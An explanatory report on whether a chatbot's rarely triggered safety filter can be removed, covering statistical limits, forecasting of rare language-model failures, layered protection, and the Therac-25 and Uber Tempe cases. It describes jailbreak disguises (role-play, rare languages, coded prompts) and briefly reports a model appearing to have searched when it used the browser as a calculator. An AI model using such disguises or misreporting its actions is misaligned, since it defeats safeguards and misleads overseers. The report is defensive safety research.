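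They then consider an observer with real prior beliefs. In their example, the observer tests a program for only 1,000 hours and wants to claim that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. In the cases they work out, the observer must have believed almost exactly that before the test, so the 1,000 hours add almost nothing.

They suggest designing the surroundings so that nobody has to rely on extremely reliable software. They cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry, under which engineers may never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs a lower failure rate must add separate protections. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the engineering standard IEC 61508 also recommends statistical testing, with the caveat that such tests can hardly demonstrate the very highest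 levels of reliability.

### Adding prior evidence

Strigini later worked on a method that partly answers this pessimism, called conservative Bayesian inference (CBI). *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) applies it to automated cars. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate. Few people can justify one, and when the test produces no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior's shape. CBI needs only a partial statement, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000". Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and CBI uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

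The filter makes a small example. The managers want to claim that true activations come no more than four times a year. Before looking at the count, they have some confidence, θ, that the rate is really no more than once in ten years. The least favourable prior puts all of that confidence at exactly once in ten years and all of the remaining doubt just above four a year. After T years with no events, the confidence they can claim is at least

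θe^(−0.1T) / (θe^(−0.1T) + (1 − θ)e^(−4T))

The table gives the result for a sceptic, an undecided manager and an optimist.

| Prior confidence in once in ten years or less | Confidence in four a year or less after 90 quiet days | The same after one quiet year | Quiet time needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 85% | 16 months |
| 50% | 72% | 98% | 9 months |
| 90% | 96% | 99.8% | 10 weeks |

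After 90 quiet days, each manager's conclusion still mostly reflects what they believed at the start. The record multiplies the odds in favour of the low rate by only 2.6, which is too little to bring the sceptic and the optimist close to agreement. A full quiet year multiplies the odds by 49, which leaves the two only 15 percentage points apart. For the rates that worry aviation engineers, nobody can wait long enough for the data to outweigh initial beliefs.

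The prior therefore needs supporting evidence. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest simulations, the record of similar systems, and formal checks of simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a stop. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) agrees that the method could make the amount of testing feasible, but only for someone who already has relatively high confidence in the vehicle.

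This kind of evidence is harder to find for the filter's demand rate, because that rate depends on what people want to do, not on anything an engineer designed. The managers could use the records of similar chatbots. Tests showing that the model cannot produce a usable weapons recipe even with the filter off would also justify high confidence, as long as the managers keep that model. A manager who is 90% confident only because nothing has happened yet is using the same 90 days as evidence twice.

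CBI does not overturn the earlier papers, and Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will remain too high for anyone to verify. But people who use CBI must write down how much of their confidence came from the record and how much they already had, so others can challenge the confidence they started with.

### Assumptions that fail for AI safeguards

All the limits so far assume that requests are independent, that users and the model stay the same, that the company recognises every true activation, and that nobody adapts to the filter. Each of these assumptions can fail for a chatbot.

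**Independent trials.** One person planning an attack may send 20 dangerous requests in an evening and none for the rest of the year. If dangerous requests come in bursts of 20, the company has in effect been counting bursts. Its record is still consistent with about 12 bursts a year, but these would contain about 240 dangerous requests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends CBI to such cases by adding a second unknown, the chance that a run fails when the run before it failed. The company could also count people or campaigns instead of requests, if it can tell them apart.

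**Unchanged users and model.** Suppose the company replaced the model after 60 of the 90 days. Only the last 30 days of evidence then apply to the current model, and the limit rises from 12 true activations a year to 36. Discarding the first 60 days may be too strict if the two models are similar. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes giving old evidence less weight when automated cars move to a new area. If the company gave the first 60 days half weight, the limit would be about 18 a year. Half weight is difficult to justify, especially if the new model has abilities the old one lacked.

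**Complete detection.** Reviewers may have read only a few of the 450,000 blocked requests. If they read a random 2,000 and found nothing dangerous, the rule of three applies only to those 2,000. Up to 0.15% of the blocked requests could still be dangerous, which is about 675 in 90 days or 2,700 a year. Including requests the filter misses, the total could be 3,400 a year, instead of the 15 estimated from all 900 million requests.

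The 80% catch rate is uncertain too, because it comes from test prompts. If the filter catches only 10% of real demands, 12 activations a year would mean about 120 demands.

Limits calculated from a low count of activations assume that attackers don't adapt. Attackers who find a disguise that works can share it, and their attempts may then succeed without adding to the count. The requests were also all counted while the filter was on, so the limits leave out anyone it deterred. Counting more requests can't fix either problem.

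Better units, weighting and more reviews can partly fix the first three problems. Forecasts that use a model's scores on test prompts to predict its rarest failures at full scale can add information that a simple count lacks, though they also depend on the prompts resembling real use. To test the filter against attackers who adapt, the company needs people who try to defeat it.

### Why people misread quiet records

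Most people judge a rarely triggered safeguard by experience rather than by calculating a confidence limit. Experiments suggest that experience leads people to give rare events too little weight.

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students in Haifa choices between two gambles with real payoffs. Half of the students read a description of each gamble's outcomes and probabilities. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could click each as often as they liked to see sample outcomes before choosing which gamble to play for money. The study used six pairs of gambles, and 25 students in each group faced each pair.

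One problem closely resembles the decision to keep a safeguard. The students chose between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble loses 3.2 points on average, so the sure loss is slightly better. Of the students who read the description, 64% accepted the sure loss, compared with 28% of those who learned by clicking. Over all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. All six differences were in the direction expected if people who learn from experience underweight rare events, although one was not statistically significant.

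This happened largely because the students looked at very few outcomes. They typically clicked 15 times, or about seven times per button, and 78% of them saw the rare event less often than its true probability implied. Seven clicks without the event are still consistent with a true rate of up to 35%, by the exact version of the rule of three. But people chose the button with a rare bad outcome 92% of the time when that outcome had turned up less often than expected, compared with 50% when it had turned up at least as often as expected.

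Psychologists disagree about what the experiment shows. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that sampling error explains the gap. On this view, the students judged what they had seen reasonably well, but had seen too little. Barron and Ursino (2013) report this objection in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* and argue that sampling error does not fully explain the gap.

The dispute affects which remedy will work. If small samples are the whole cause, managers can correct the error by pooling records from several years or several companies. If people also underweight rare events when their records show the true rate, longer records will not be enough, and someone should give managers the estimated probabilities in writing. Written probabilities could cause the opposite error, because in many earlier experiments people who read a description gave rare events too much weight.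 A manager who reads a vivid account of a nerve-agent attack next to a very small probability may keep a filter that does almost nothing.

It is also unclear how well students' choices over a few cents predict a company's decisions. The "rare" events in those choices had probabilities between 2.5% and 20%, far higher than those of the severe harms a filter is meant to stop. Still, the sampling problem gets worse as events become rarer, because a person may not see one even in a long career.

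Near misses can also mislead people. In experiments that Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley published in 2008, participants judged the manager of a space mission. When the mission had narrowly escaped failure by luck, they rated the manager much more like a successful one than a failed one. People who knew about earlier lucky escapes were also more willing to take the same kind of risk. They seem to have treated each escape as evidence that the system was robust.

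For the chatbot company, a near miss might be a dangerous request that passed the filter and caused no harm only because the user gave up too early. That is a demand on which the filter failed, though the managers could record it as a day without harm. Even a request that the filter caught should raise their estimate of the demand rate. The first confirmed activation raises the upper limit in the table of Poisson limits from 15 demands a year to 24. An activation is also some evidence that the filter works, so it is a poor reason to remove the filter.

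Managers can also give near misses too much weight. After an accident, investigators almost always find earlier near misses and call them warnings, but they seldom check how many similar incidents happened in places that had no accident. If near misses are just as common where nothing goes wrong, they predict very little. To use them as evidence, managers would have to decide beforehand what counts as a near miss, log every one, and check whether the number changes when the users or the model change.

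## Forecasting rare language-model failures at deployment scale

Suppose the chatbot company tries 1,000 test prompts for a weapons recipe with the filter off, and the model refuses them all. Counting refusals treats all the prompts as equally safe, but some may have come close to getting a recipe. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and a recipe on the next. By running each prompt many times, the company can estimate its chance of getting a recipe. It can then estimate how much higher that chance would be for the worst prompt in a million than for the worst in a thousand.

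### Elicitation probability

The elicitation probability of a prompt is the chance that a single answer sampled from the model shows the unwanted behaviour. If 3 of 10,000 answers to a prompt contain an unwanted recipe, the prompt's estimated elicitation probability is 0.0003.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that testing each prompt once misses most small probabilities of a harmful answer. They put 313 harmful questions to five small open models without trying to get around refusal training. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each question once, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6% of the questions got a harmful answer. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per question, 74% got at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

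### The Gumbel-tail method

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, turn elicitation probabilities into a forecast. Most of the team worked at Anthropic. Their main procedure, the Gumbel-tail method, has six steps:

1. Draw m test prompts from the same source as the prompts expected in deployment.
2. Estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, p.
3. Convert p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A higher p gives a higher score.
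4. Rank the prompts and estimate S, the share of all prompts that would score above each one. With 1,000 prompts, S is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 1 in 100 for the tenth highest.
5. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores.
6. To forecast the highest score among n prompts, set S to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Convert it back with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

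The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three distributions. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, log S falls in a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues argue by analogy, without proof, that elicitation scores behave this way. When developers train language models, errors shrink predictably as they use more computation, and picking the best of many prompts is also a kind of optimisation. The accuracy of the line's forecasts in tests is a better reason to trust it.

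### An invented example

Suppose the highest elicitation probability among the company's 1,000 prompts is 0.001, the tenth highest is 0.0001, and the other eight lie on a line between them. The two scores are −1.93 and −2.22, and the fitted line has a ≈ −8.0 and b ≈ −22.4.

The extrapolation is easier to follow in terms of −log p, which is 9.21 for the 1-in-100 prompt and 6.91 for the 1-in-1,000 prompt, or three quarters as much. The straight line implies that each further tenfold increase in prompts also multiplies −log p by three quarters.

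| Number of prompts | −log p | Score ψ | Forecast of the highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (tested) | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | −1.65 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | −1.36 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | −1.07 | 5.4% |
| 10,000,000 | 2.19 | −0.78 | 11% |

No test prompt got the recipe more than once in 1,000 tries, but the most successful of a million such prompts would get it about once in 18 tries. The chatbot's 10 million daily requests may include very few attempts to get the recipe, in which case the company would take more than a day to reach the million prompts in the bottom row.

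Jones and colleagues use the same line to forecast three measures of risk.

| Measure | Question it answers | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | How often would the best of n prompts succeed? | 2.1% for 100,000 prompts |
| Behaviour frequency | What share of prompts succeed more often than a chosen threshold? | About 1 in 6.6 million succeed more than 10% of the time |
| Aggregate risk | How likely is at least one harmful answer if someone tries n prompts once each? | About 42% for 100,000 prompts |

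Aggregate risk is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). The 42% figure is based on the assumption that the lower-scoring 99% of prompts never succeed. This figure is 20 times the worst-query risk because many small chances add up. The same calculation gives an average of about 5.4 harmful answers per million attempts. This average is the most useful result for deciding whether to remove a safeguard, because the company can multiply it by the number of attempts per year to estimate the demand rate.

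### Accuracy in the original tests

To test the method on misuse, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They measured elicitation probabilities on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both, which date from 2024 and are several generations old. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

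Forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases, compared with 72% across all sizes. The method underestimated worst-query risk 34% of the time, while a simpler log-normal baseline did so 72% of the time. The baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary prompts determine its forecast for extreme ones. For decisions about safeguards, overestimating risk is safer than underestimating it.

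The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

In most of these tests, p was the probability of one exact sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling answers. A model can give the same instructions in many other words, so this understates the real risk. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team instead sampled at least 100 answers per prompt and searched each for a keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the forecasts extended only to 10,000 prompts. In some cases, the worst prompt succeeded less than half the time in the evaluation set but more than half the time in the larger set. The method predicted 75% of these cases.

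None of the tests extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold for billions of prompts, but they could not check it at that scale.

### Reducing the number of samples

Direct sampling requires many answers when p, the probability that a prompt produces a harmful answer, is small. At p = 0.0001, it takes 10,000 answers on average to get one harmful answer, so getting one from each of 1,000 such prompts would take about ten million.

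Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They make an unsafe copy of the model by suppressing the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing, then sample answers from the copy. An automatic judge marks the harmful ones. Each harmful answer counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it:

estimated p = (1/k) × Σ (probability under the original ÷ probability under the copy)

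The sum runs over the harmful answers among k samples. Suppose the copy gives 200 harmful answers in 500, and the original is 4,000 times less likely to write each of them. The estimate is 0.4 ÷ 4,000, or 0.0001. At that rate, sampling the original 500 times would produce no harmful answers about 95% of the time.

The ratios vary from answer to answer, and the estimate becomes erratic if the copy differs too much from the original. The team therefore blends the two models' predictions, or lets the copy write only the first few words, and searches for the combination with the least error. This method matched the results of direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

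Angell and colleagues also had the chatbot Grok-3 reword 309 of the questions in 25 ways each, for 7,725 prompts in total. Rewording could change the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For Phi-4, the probability for one question about spreading xenophobia went from less than one in a million to 19%. A company that tests only one wording of each dangerous request could therefore greatly misjudge its model.

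They then used a random 30% of the 7,725 prompts to predict the highest risk in the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This gives limited support for long-range forecasting, because the second set was only a little over twice as large as the first, and the team used the observed distribution without extrapolating its tail. A random split also puts rewordings of the same question in both sets. The test does show that measured probabilities carry over to similar prompts.

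### Later tests and criticism

The most direct criticism of the Gumbel-tail method is in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026). They used real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

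They trace the errors to three sources. Chance variation in the top scores usually makes the forecast too high. A true tail that curves away from the straight line can make it too high or too low. A rare kind of prompt missing from the evaluation set makes it too low. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 uses a disguise that succeeds 30% of the time. A set of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of containing no such attempt, while 100,000 attempts would contain about ten. The company in the example would forecast a worst-query risk of 2.1% when the true figure was at least 30%.

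This may explain why Jones and colleagues seldom underestimated the risk. A single model wrote all of their misuse prompts, so the prompts were probably more alike than those of thousands of real users. For a public chatbot, the WildChat result is a better indication of whether a forecast will be too high or too low, though that study used a crude measure of harm and fairly small models.

Other methods avoid extrapolation. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, break a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one prompt in ten reaches a first level of severity, one in ten of those reaches a second, and so on, four levels give a probability of one in 10,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models, including the newer GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. But a program generated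 the prompts, so the probabilities apply only to that artificial mix and are not rates among real users.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's forecasts of bad replies with the rates in real traffic after release. To make the forecasts, OpenAI had a new model write the next reply in conversations that users had held with an earlier model, then counted the bad replies. Across 60 comparisons, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4, of how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while appearing to have searched, was too low by a factor of 21.

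For behaviour common enough to be counted, simulating deployment gives stronger evidence than any extrapolation, because the prompts come from actual users. However, Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million.

### Forecasts with and without the filter

To decide about the filter, the company needs two forecasts on the same prompts, one for the model alone and one for the model with the filter. In the example, the model alone gives about 5.4 harmful answers per million attempts. If the filter stops 80% of harmful answers whatever the prompt, the figure falls to about 1.1. If it stops every ordinary prompt but misses the disguised ones, and the disguised ones have the highest elicitation probabilities, the worst-query risk doesn't fall.

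The company should fit both forecasts to the same sample. When Jones and colleagues forecast aggregate risk from 1,000 prompts, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of 20. A filter that stops 80% of harmful answers changes the risk by only a factor of five, which errors of that size could easily hide if the samples were separate. Running the filter over the same sampled answers removes much of the difference due to chance. If the filter checks the user's prompt, any prompt it always blocks has an elicitation probability of zero and no finite score. The company then has to fit the line to the prompts that get through, so it needs to start with more prompts.

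The forecast for the model alone can justify removing the safeguard if the risk would be acceptable even with a large error in the forecast. Suppose the managers would accept one harmful answer in ten years. With 10,000 attempts a year, the forecast is 0.054 harmful answers a year, which is within the limit. If that forecast is too low by a factor of 20, the true figure is about one a year, and removal would be a mistake. With 100 attempts a year, even an error of that size leaves about one harmful answer in 90 years.

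The managers should decide in advance how much worse an underestimate would be than an overestimate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared ways of estimating the chance that small models produce a given rare word. The method with the lower bias generally did best when both kinds of error counted equally, but one that tended to overestimate could do better when underestimates were penalized more heavily. Some methods often returned exactly zero because their search had found no prompt that triggered the word. A company that treated such a zero as proof of safety would repeat the mistake of assuming that a risk is absent because the logs show few incidents.

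### Where the forecasts fail

These forecasts all assume that future prompts will resemble the tested ones. Schwarzer and Niekum tested a model that had to keep a password secret, taking the evaluation prompts only from the mildest kind of attack and the deployment prompts from the other kinds. The squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. Ordinary use changes too. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, though changes to the system's instructions may explain part of this. Testing on prompts from recent traffic helps with gradual change, but those prompts cannot represent people the filter still deters.

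Attackers who adapt are a harder problem, which Jones and colleagues did not test. They calculate aggregate risk as if each prompt were tried once, but a real attacker can keep the best prompt and repeat it. In the example, the best of 100,000 prompts succeeds 2.1% of the time, so repeating it 100 times would give about an 87% chance of at least one success. Attackers can also improve a promising prompt step by step. For attackers who adapt, the forecast is closer to a lower limit on the risk than to an estimate of it.

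A new model needs a new forecast as well as a new count of activations. The company can reuse its old prompts, but they may not reveal what the new model can do. For instance, if the chatbot gains the ability to run laboratory software, no earlier user will have asked it to.

The forecast also depends on how accurately a person or program judges which answers are harmful. If an automatic judge wrongly marks one harmless answer in 1,000 as a recipe, every prompt will seem to have an elicitation probability of about 0.001 or more, as high as the top prompt in the example, and the extrapolation will be meaningless. Missed recipes distort the forecast less if they are spread evenly, since missing half of them only halves the estimates. They distort it more if the judge consistently misses one style of answer, such as a recipe in code. The company can have experts read the answers marked harmful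 from its ten highest-scoring prompts, because those ten determine the line. The experts also have to read a sample of the answers the judge passed, to find prompts it scored too low.

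## Checking whether other protections cover the same failures

The hypothetical chatbot company uses both refusal training and a filter, an arrangement engineers call layered protection. A request causes harm only if every layer fails to stop it, so the managers can safely remove the filter if the other layers would stop the requests it stops now. They may think this is the case because refusal training already stops most dangerous requests. But they can't determine this from each layer's average reliability, since two good layers may fail on the same requests.

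### Failures that layers share

Suppose refusal training and the filter each miss 1 dangerous request in 100. If they fail independently, a request that gets past one of them is no more likely than any other to get past the other. Both then miss 0.01 × 0.01 of the requests, or 1 in 10,000. But suppose a tenth of each layer's misses have a common cause, such as a disguise that defeats both. That cause alone lets through 1 request in 1,000. With p for each layer's probability of failure on demand (PFD) and β for the share of misses with a common cause, the approximate formula is:

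probability that both layers fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The table applies it to two layers that each miss 1 request in 100.

| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Requests that get past both layers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 |
| 50% | 1 in 199 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 |

If even 1% of each layer's misses have a common cause, roughly twice as many requests get past both layers as would if the misses were independent. At 10%, the common cause accounts for nearly all joint failures, so improving each layer separately achieves little. Halving the misses unique to each layer would lower the joint failure rate only from 1 in 925 to 1 in 980.

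Common causes also affect the choice of which layer to remove. Suppose the company has a third layer, a team that reviews suspicious accounts, which also misses 1 request in 100 but independently of the other two. If a tenth of the misses by refusal training and the filter come from common causes, removing the filter lets 1 request in 10,000 past both remaining layers. Removing the reviewers lets through 1 in 925, almost 11 times as many, even though all three layers are equally reliable on average.

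A chatbot's protections could fail together from a common cause. A filter built from the same language model as the chatbot may have the same blind spots, such as a language in which neither had much training. Two layers may also depend on the same server, or on the same employee paying attention.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. In six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) lists overconfidence in software among the causes.

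AECL and a French company, CGR, had made two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, by adding a computer to older designs that could run without one. Both machines kept the standard hardware interlocks, which stop a machine from operating in an unsafe state. The Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and separate circuits that monitored how the machine scanned the electron beam to spread the dose.

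AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer and gave the software more responsibility for safety. According to Leveson and Turner, it chose to keep only some of the hardware protections from earlier machines. The Therac-25 still had interlocks that cut the power when hardware malfunctioned, but a software error could set up a dangerous treatment even when all the hardware was working. AECL based its decision on trust in software, not on how rarely the old interlocks had been triggered. Leveson and Turner add that more companies were making this choice, either because they thought hardware backups weren't worth the expense or because they considered software more reliable.

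In its March 1983 safety analysis, AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors and apparently excluded any that remained. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion and gave no justification. The figure seems to have covered only failures of the computer's hardware, so it provided almost no evidence about whether the software could replace the interlocks.

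The first known overdose happened in Marietta, Georgia, on 3 June 1985. The patient told the technician that the machine had burned her, and the technician replied that this was impossible. When the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it, its engineers told him it could not. Overdoses followed in Hamilton, Ontario, in July and in Yakima, Washington, in December.

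AECL blamed the Hamilton accident on a faulty switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault. After changing the switch, the company claimed that safety had improved by five orders of magnitude. Leveson and Turner suspect that someone had multiplied the switch's failure probability by those of the other interlocks. That calculation would have left out the software, which could cause an overdose even when the switch worked.

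On 21 March 1986, a patient in Tyler, Texas, received an overdose. AECL again said an overdose was impossible and suggested that the hospital might have an electrical problem. The hospital found none and returned the machine to service on 7 April. Four days later, a second patient there received an overdose, and investigators finally found a software fault. The sixth accident, in Yakima in January 1987, exposed another software fault.

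The machine's dose monitors did not provide an independent check, because the electron beam that injured the patient also overloaded them. The beam reached them unspread and at high current, and they indicated a low dose. An engineer who had tested the monitors only at normal doses could have found them highly reliable without learning how they would perform in an accident.

After the Therac-25 accidents, investigators found related faults in the Therac-20's software. Leveson and Turner report that nobody had noticed them because the Therac-20's hardware interlocks had prevented any injuries. The machine's safety record depended on both its software and its hardware, so it was poor evidence that the software would be safe alone. A company can make the same mistake with a chatbot if it cites years without a serious incident as evidence that refusal training works, when a filter was also running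 throughout.

AECL later added hardware protections, including a circuit that shut off the beam after a single pulse if it detected an unsafe level of radiation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had concluded that software alone could not ensure safe operation. An FDA official pointed out that the machines had run for thousands of hours without an accident, and that testing was unlikely to find every error that depended on an operator's exact timing.

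Leveson and Turner warn against reducing the Therac-25 accidents to a single cause. AECL also investigated complaints badly, and hospitals had no independent way to check the software. Better investigation after the Marietta overdose might have prevented the later ones even without new interlocks, but it could not have prevented that first overdose. The Therac-20 is good evidence that hardware could keep at least some of the same software errors from harming patients.

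### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own automated driving system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

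Volvo had equipped the car with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Both worked when a person drove, but Uber had them switch off whenever its computer was in control. Uber's own software could brake, but if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking, it delayed its response for one second. This gave it time to check whether the danger was real and gave the human operator a chance to take over. After that, it braked up to its limit only if that would still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

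The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives the sequence of events inside Uber's system, and the final report adds the operator's movements.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switches between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and discards her earlier path at each change |
| 1.2 | It recognises that she is in the car's path and suppresses braking |
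| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Suppression ends, and the software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The reasons Uber and Volvo gave for these decisions did not include low use. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, Uber disabled Volvo's braking to "reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior" (Fortune, 2018; Automotive Fleet). Automotive Fleet notes that Uber confirmed this. For the final report, Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals. They also said the car's brake module could not prioritise one system's command over the other's if both ordered it to brake. These explanations may reflect the same concern, since confused signals and competing commands could make a car behave erratically. Uber said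 the one-second suppression had a different purpose, to prevent false alarms from causing extreme manoeuvres.

False alarms were a reasonable concern. Between September 2016 and March 2018, other vehicles rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times while the test cars were driving themselves. That count doesn't show whether needless braking caused any of these crashes, but a car that often brakes hard for no reason will probably cause some rear-end crashes.

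### What Volvo's braking would have done

Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its own system active, varying Herzberg's walking speed and angle and assuming the driver did nothing. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and braking would have begun 1.4 seconds before. In 17 versions the car missed her, because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its path. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

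Volvo had an interest in the result, and it assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The simulation also tested the system near its limit, because the system could detect pedestrians at car speeds of up to 43 mph and the car would have been going roughly that fast when braking started. However, a test by Thatcham Research, an outside organisation in Britain, supports the result. It repeated the scenario on a closed track with the same model of car and a moving dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

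The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without replacing its full capabilities. Uber's software had emergency braking, but it braked less hard than the car could, and it would not brake hard only to soften an unavoidable impact. It also could not account for the possibility that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, which Uber trained its operators to watch for. A simple list of safety functions would have missed these gaps, because it would have shown the hazard as covered.

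### One operator behind several decisions

When Uber switched off Volvo's system and suppressed its own braking, it relied on the operator to intervene. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* describes how Uber trained operators to keep their hands near the wheel and a foot near the brake, ready to take over. Until autumn 2017, a second employee also sat in the car and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then ended that role and had the operator record the events on a new tablet. The company told the NTSB that the tablet had simplified the work and that the change let it run more cars.

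Each decision may have seemed tolerable by itself because an attentive operator remained. Together, the decisions made the operator the only protection against any emergency that the software misjudged. The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked at the lower part of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. If she would have missed every hazard during that time, her PFD would have been at least 0.34, too high for even the lowest safety integrity level. The true figure may have been lower, since a driver who glances away briefly can often still react in time.

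The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. That calculation supports Uber's assumption that a person could handle such an emergency, but it doesn't show that a person would reliably be watching. Uber already had evidence that operators weren't always attentive. From April 2017 to February 2018, its infrequent checks of in-car video caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. It fired nine and retrained the others.

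An operator's reliability also depends on how often the automation fails. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing the failures of a system that seldom fails. Improving the software can therefore increase the operator's PFD, and a company that tested operators on an early, error-prone version would overestimate how well they would monitor a later one.

Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash. The company listed 37 other crashes and incidents across its fleet, and none involved a test car hitting a pedestrian. But until a few months before the crash, each car had carried two people, so some of that record came from driving with a protection Uber no longer had.

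By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had solved both technical problems with Volvo's system by moving its radars to another frequency and working with Volvo on rules for which system controlled the brakes. It also stopped suppressing emergency braking, put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that detected inattention. Uber reported no rise in false alarms, though it was now driving at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. Uber could have fixed the incompatibility before testing on public roads at 45 mph.

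### Finding the failures that only one safeguard stops

The chatbot company can examine its filter much as Volvo examined its braking, by running it on cases that get past the other protections. Suppose testers give 1,000 dangerous prompts to the model without the filter and separately record whether the filter would have stopped each one. The figures in the table are invented.

| Kind of prompt | Prompts | Filter stops | Get past refusal training | Of these, filter stops | Get past both |
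|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 500 | 475 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Role-play | 200 | 160 | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Rare language | 200 | 155 | 35 | 28 | 7 |
| Secret code | 100 | 10 | 40 | 4 | 36 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

The filter stops 80% of all the prompts but only half of those that refusal training misses, mainly because both layers do badly on coded prompts. If the company multiplied the two failure rates, 0.1 × 0.2, it would expect 20 prompts to get past both layers, but 50 do. Without the filter, 100 would get through. The filter is therefore useful for the 50 prompts that only it stops, since refusal training would stop the other 750 anyway. Over half of those 50 are in rare languages, so the filter does add protection there.

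A table like this also helps the company judge a replacement. If it plans to drop the filter and train the model to refuse more reliably, it needs to test the new model on the 50 prompts that only the filter stopped. Developers may have used those prompts in training, so testers also need new ones of the same kinds. A high score on all 1,000 prompts would be less informative, because the new model could refuse 93% of them, up from 90%, and still answer most of the rare-language prompts that the filter stopped.

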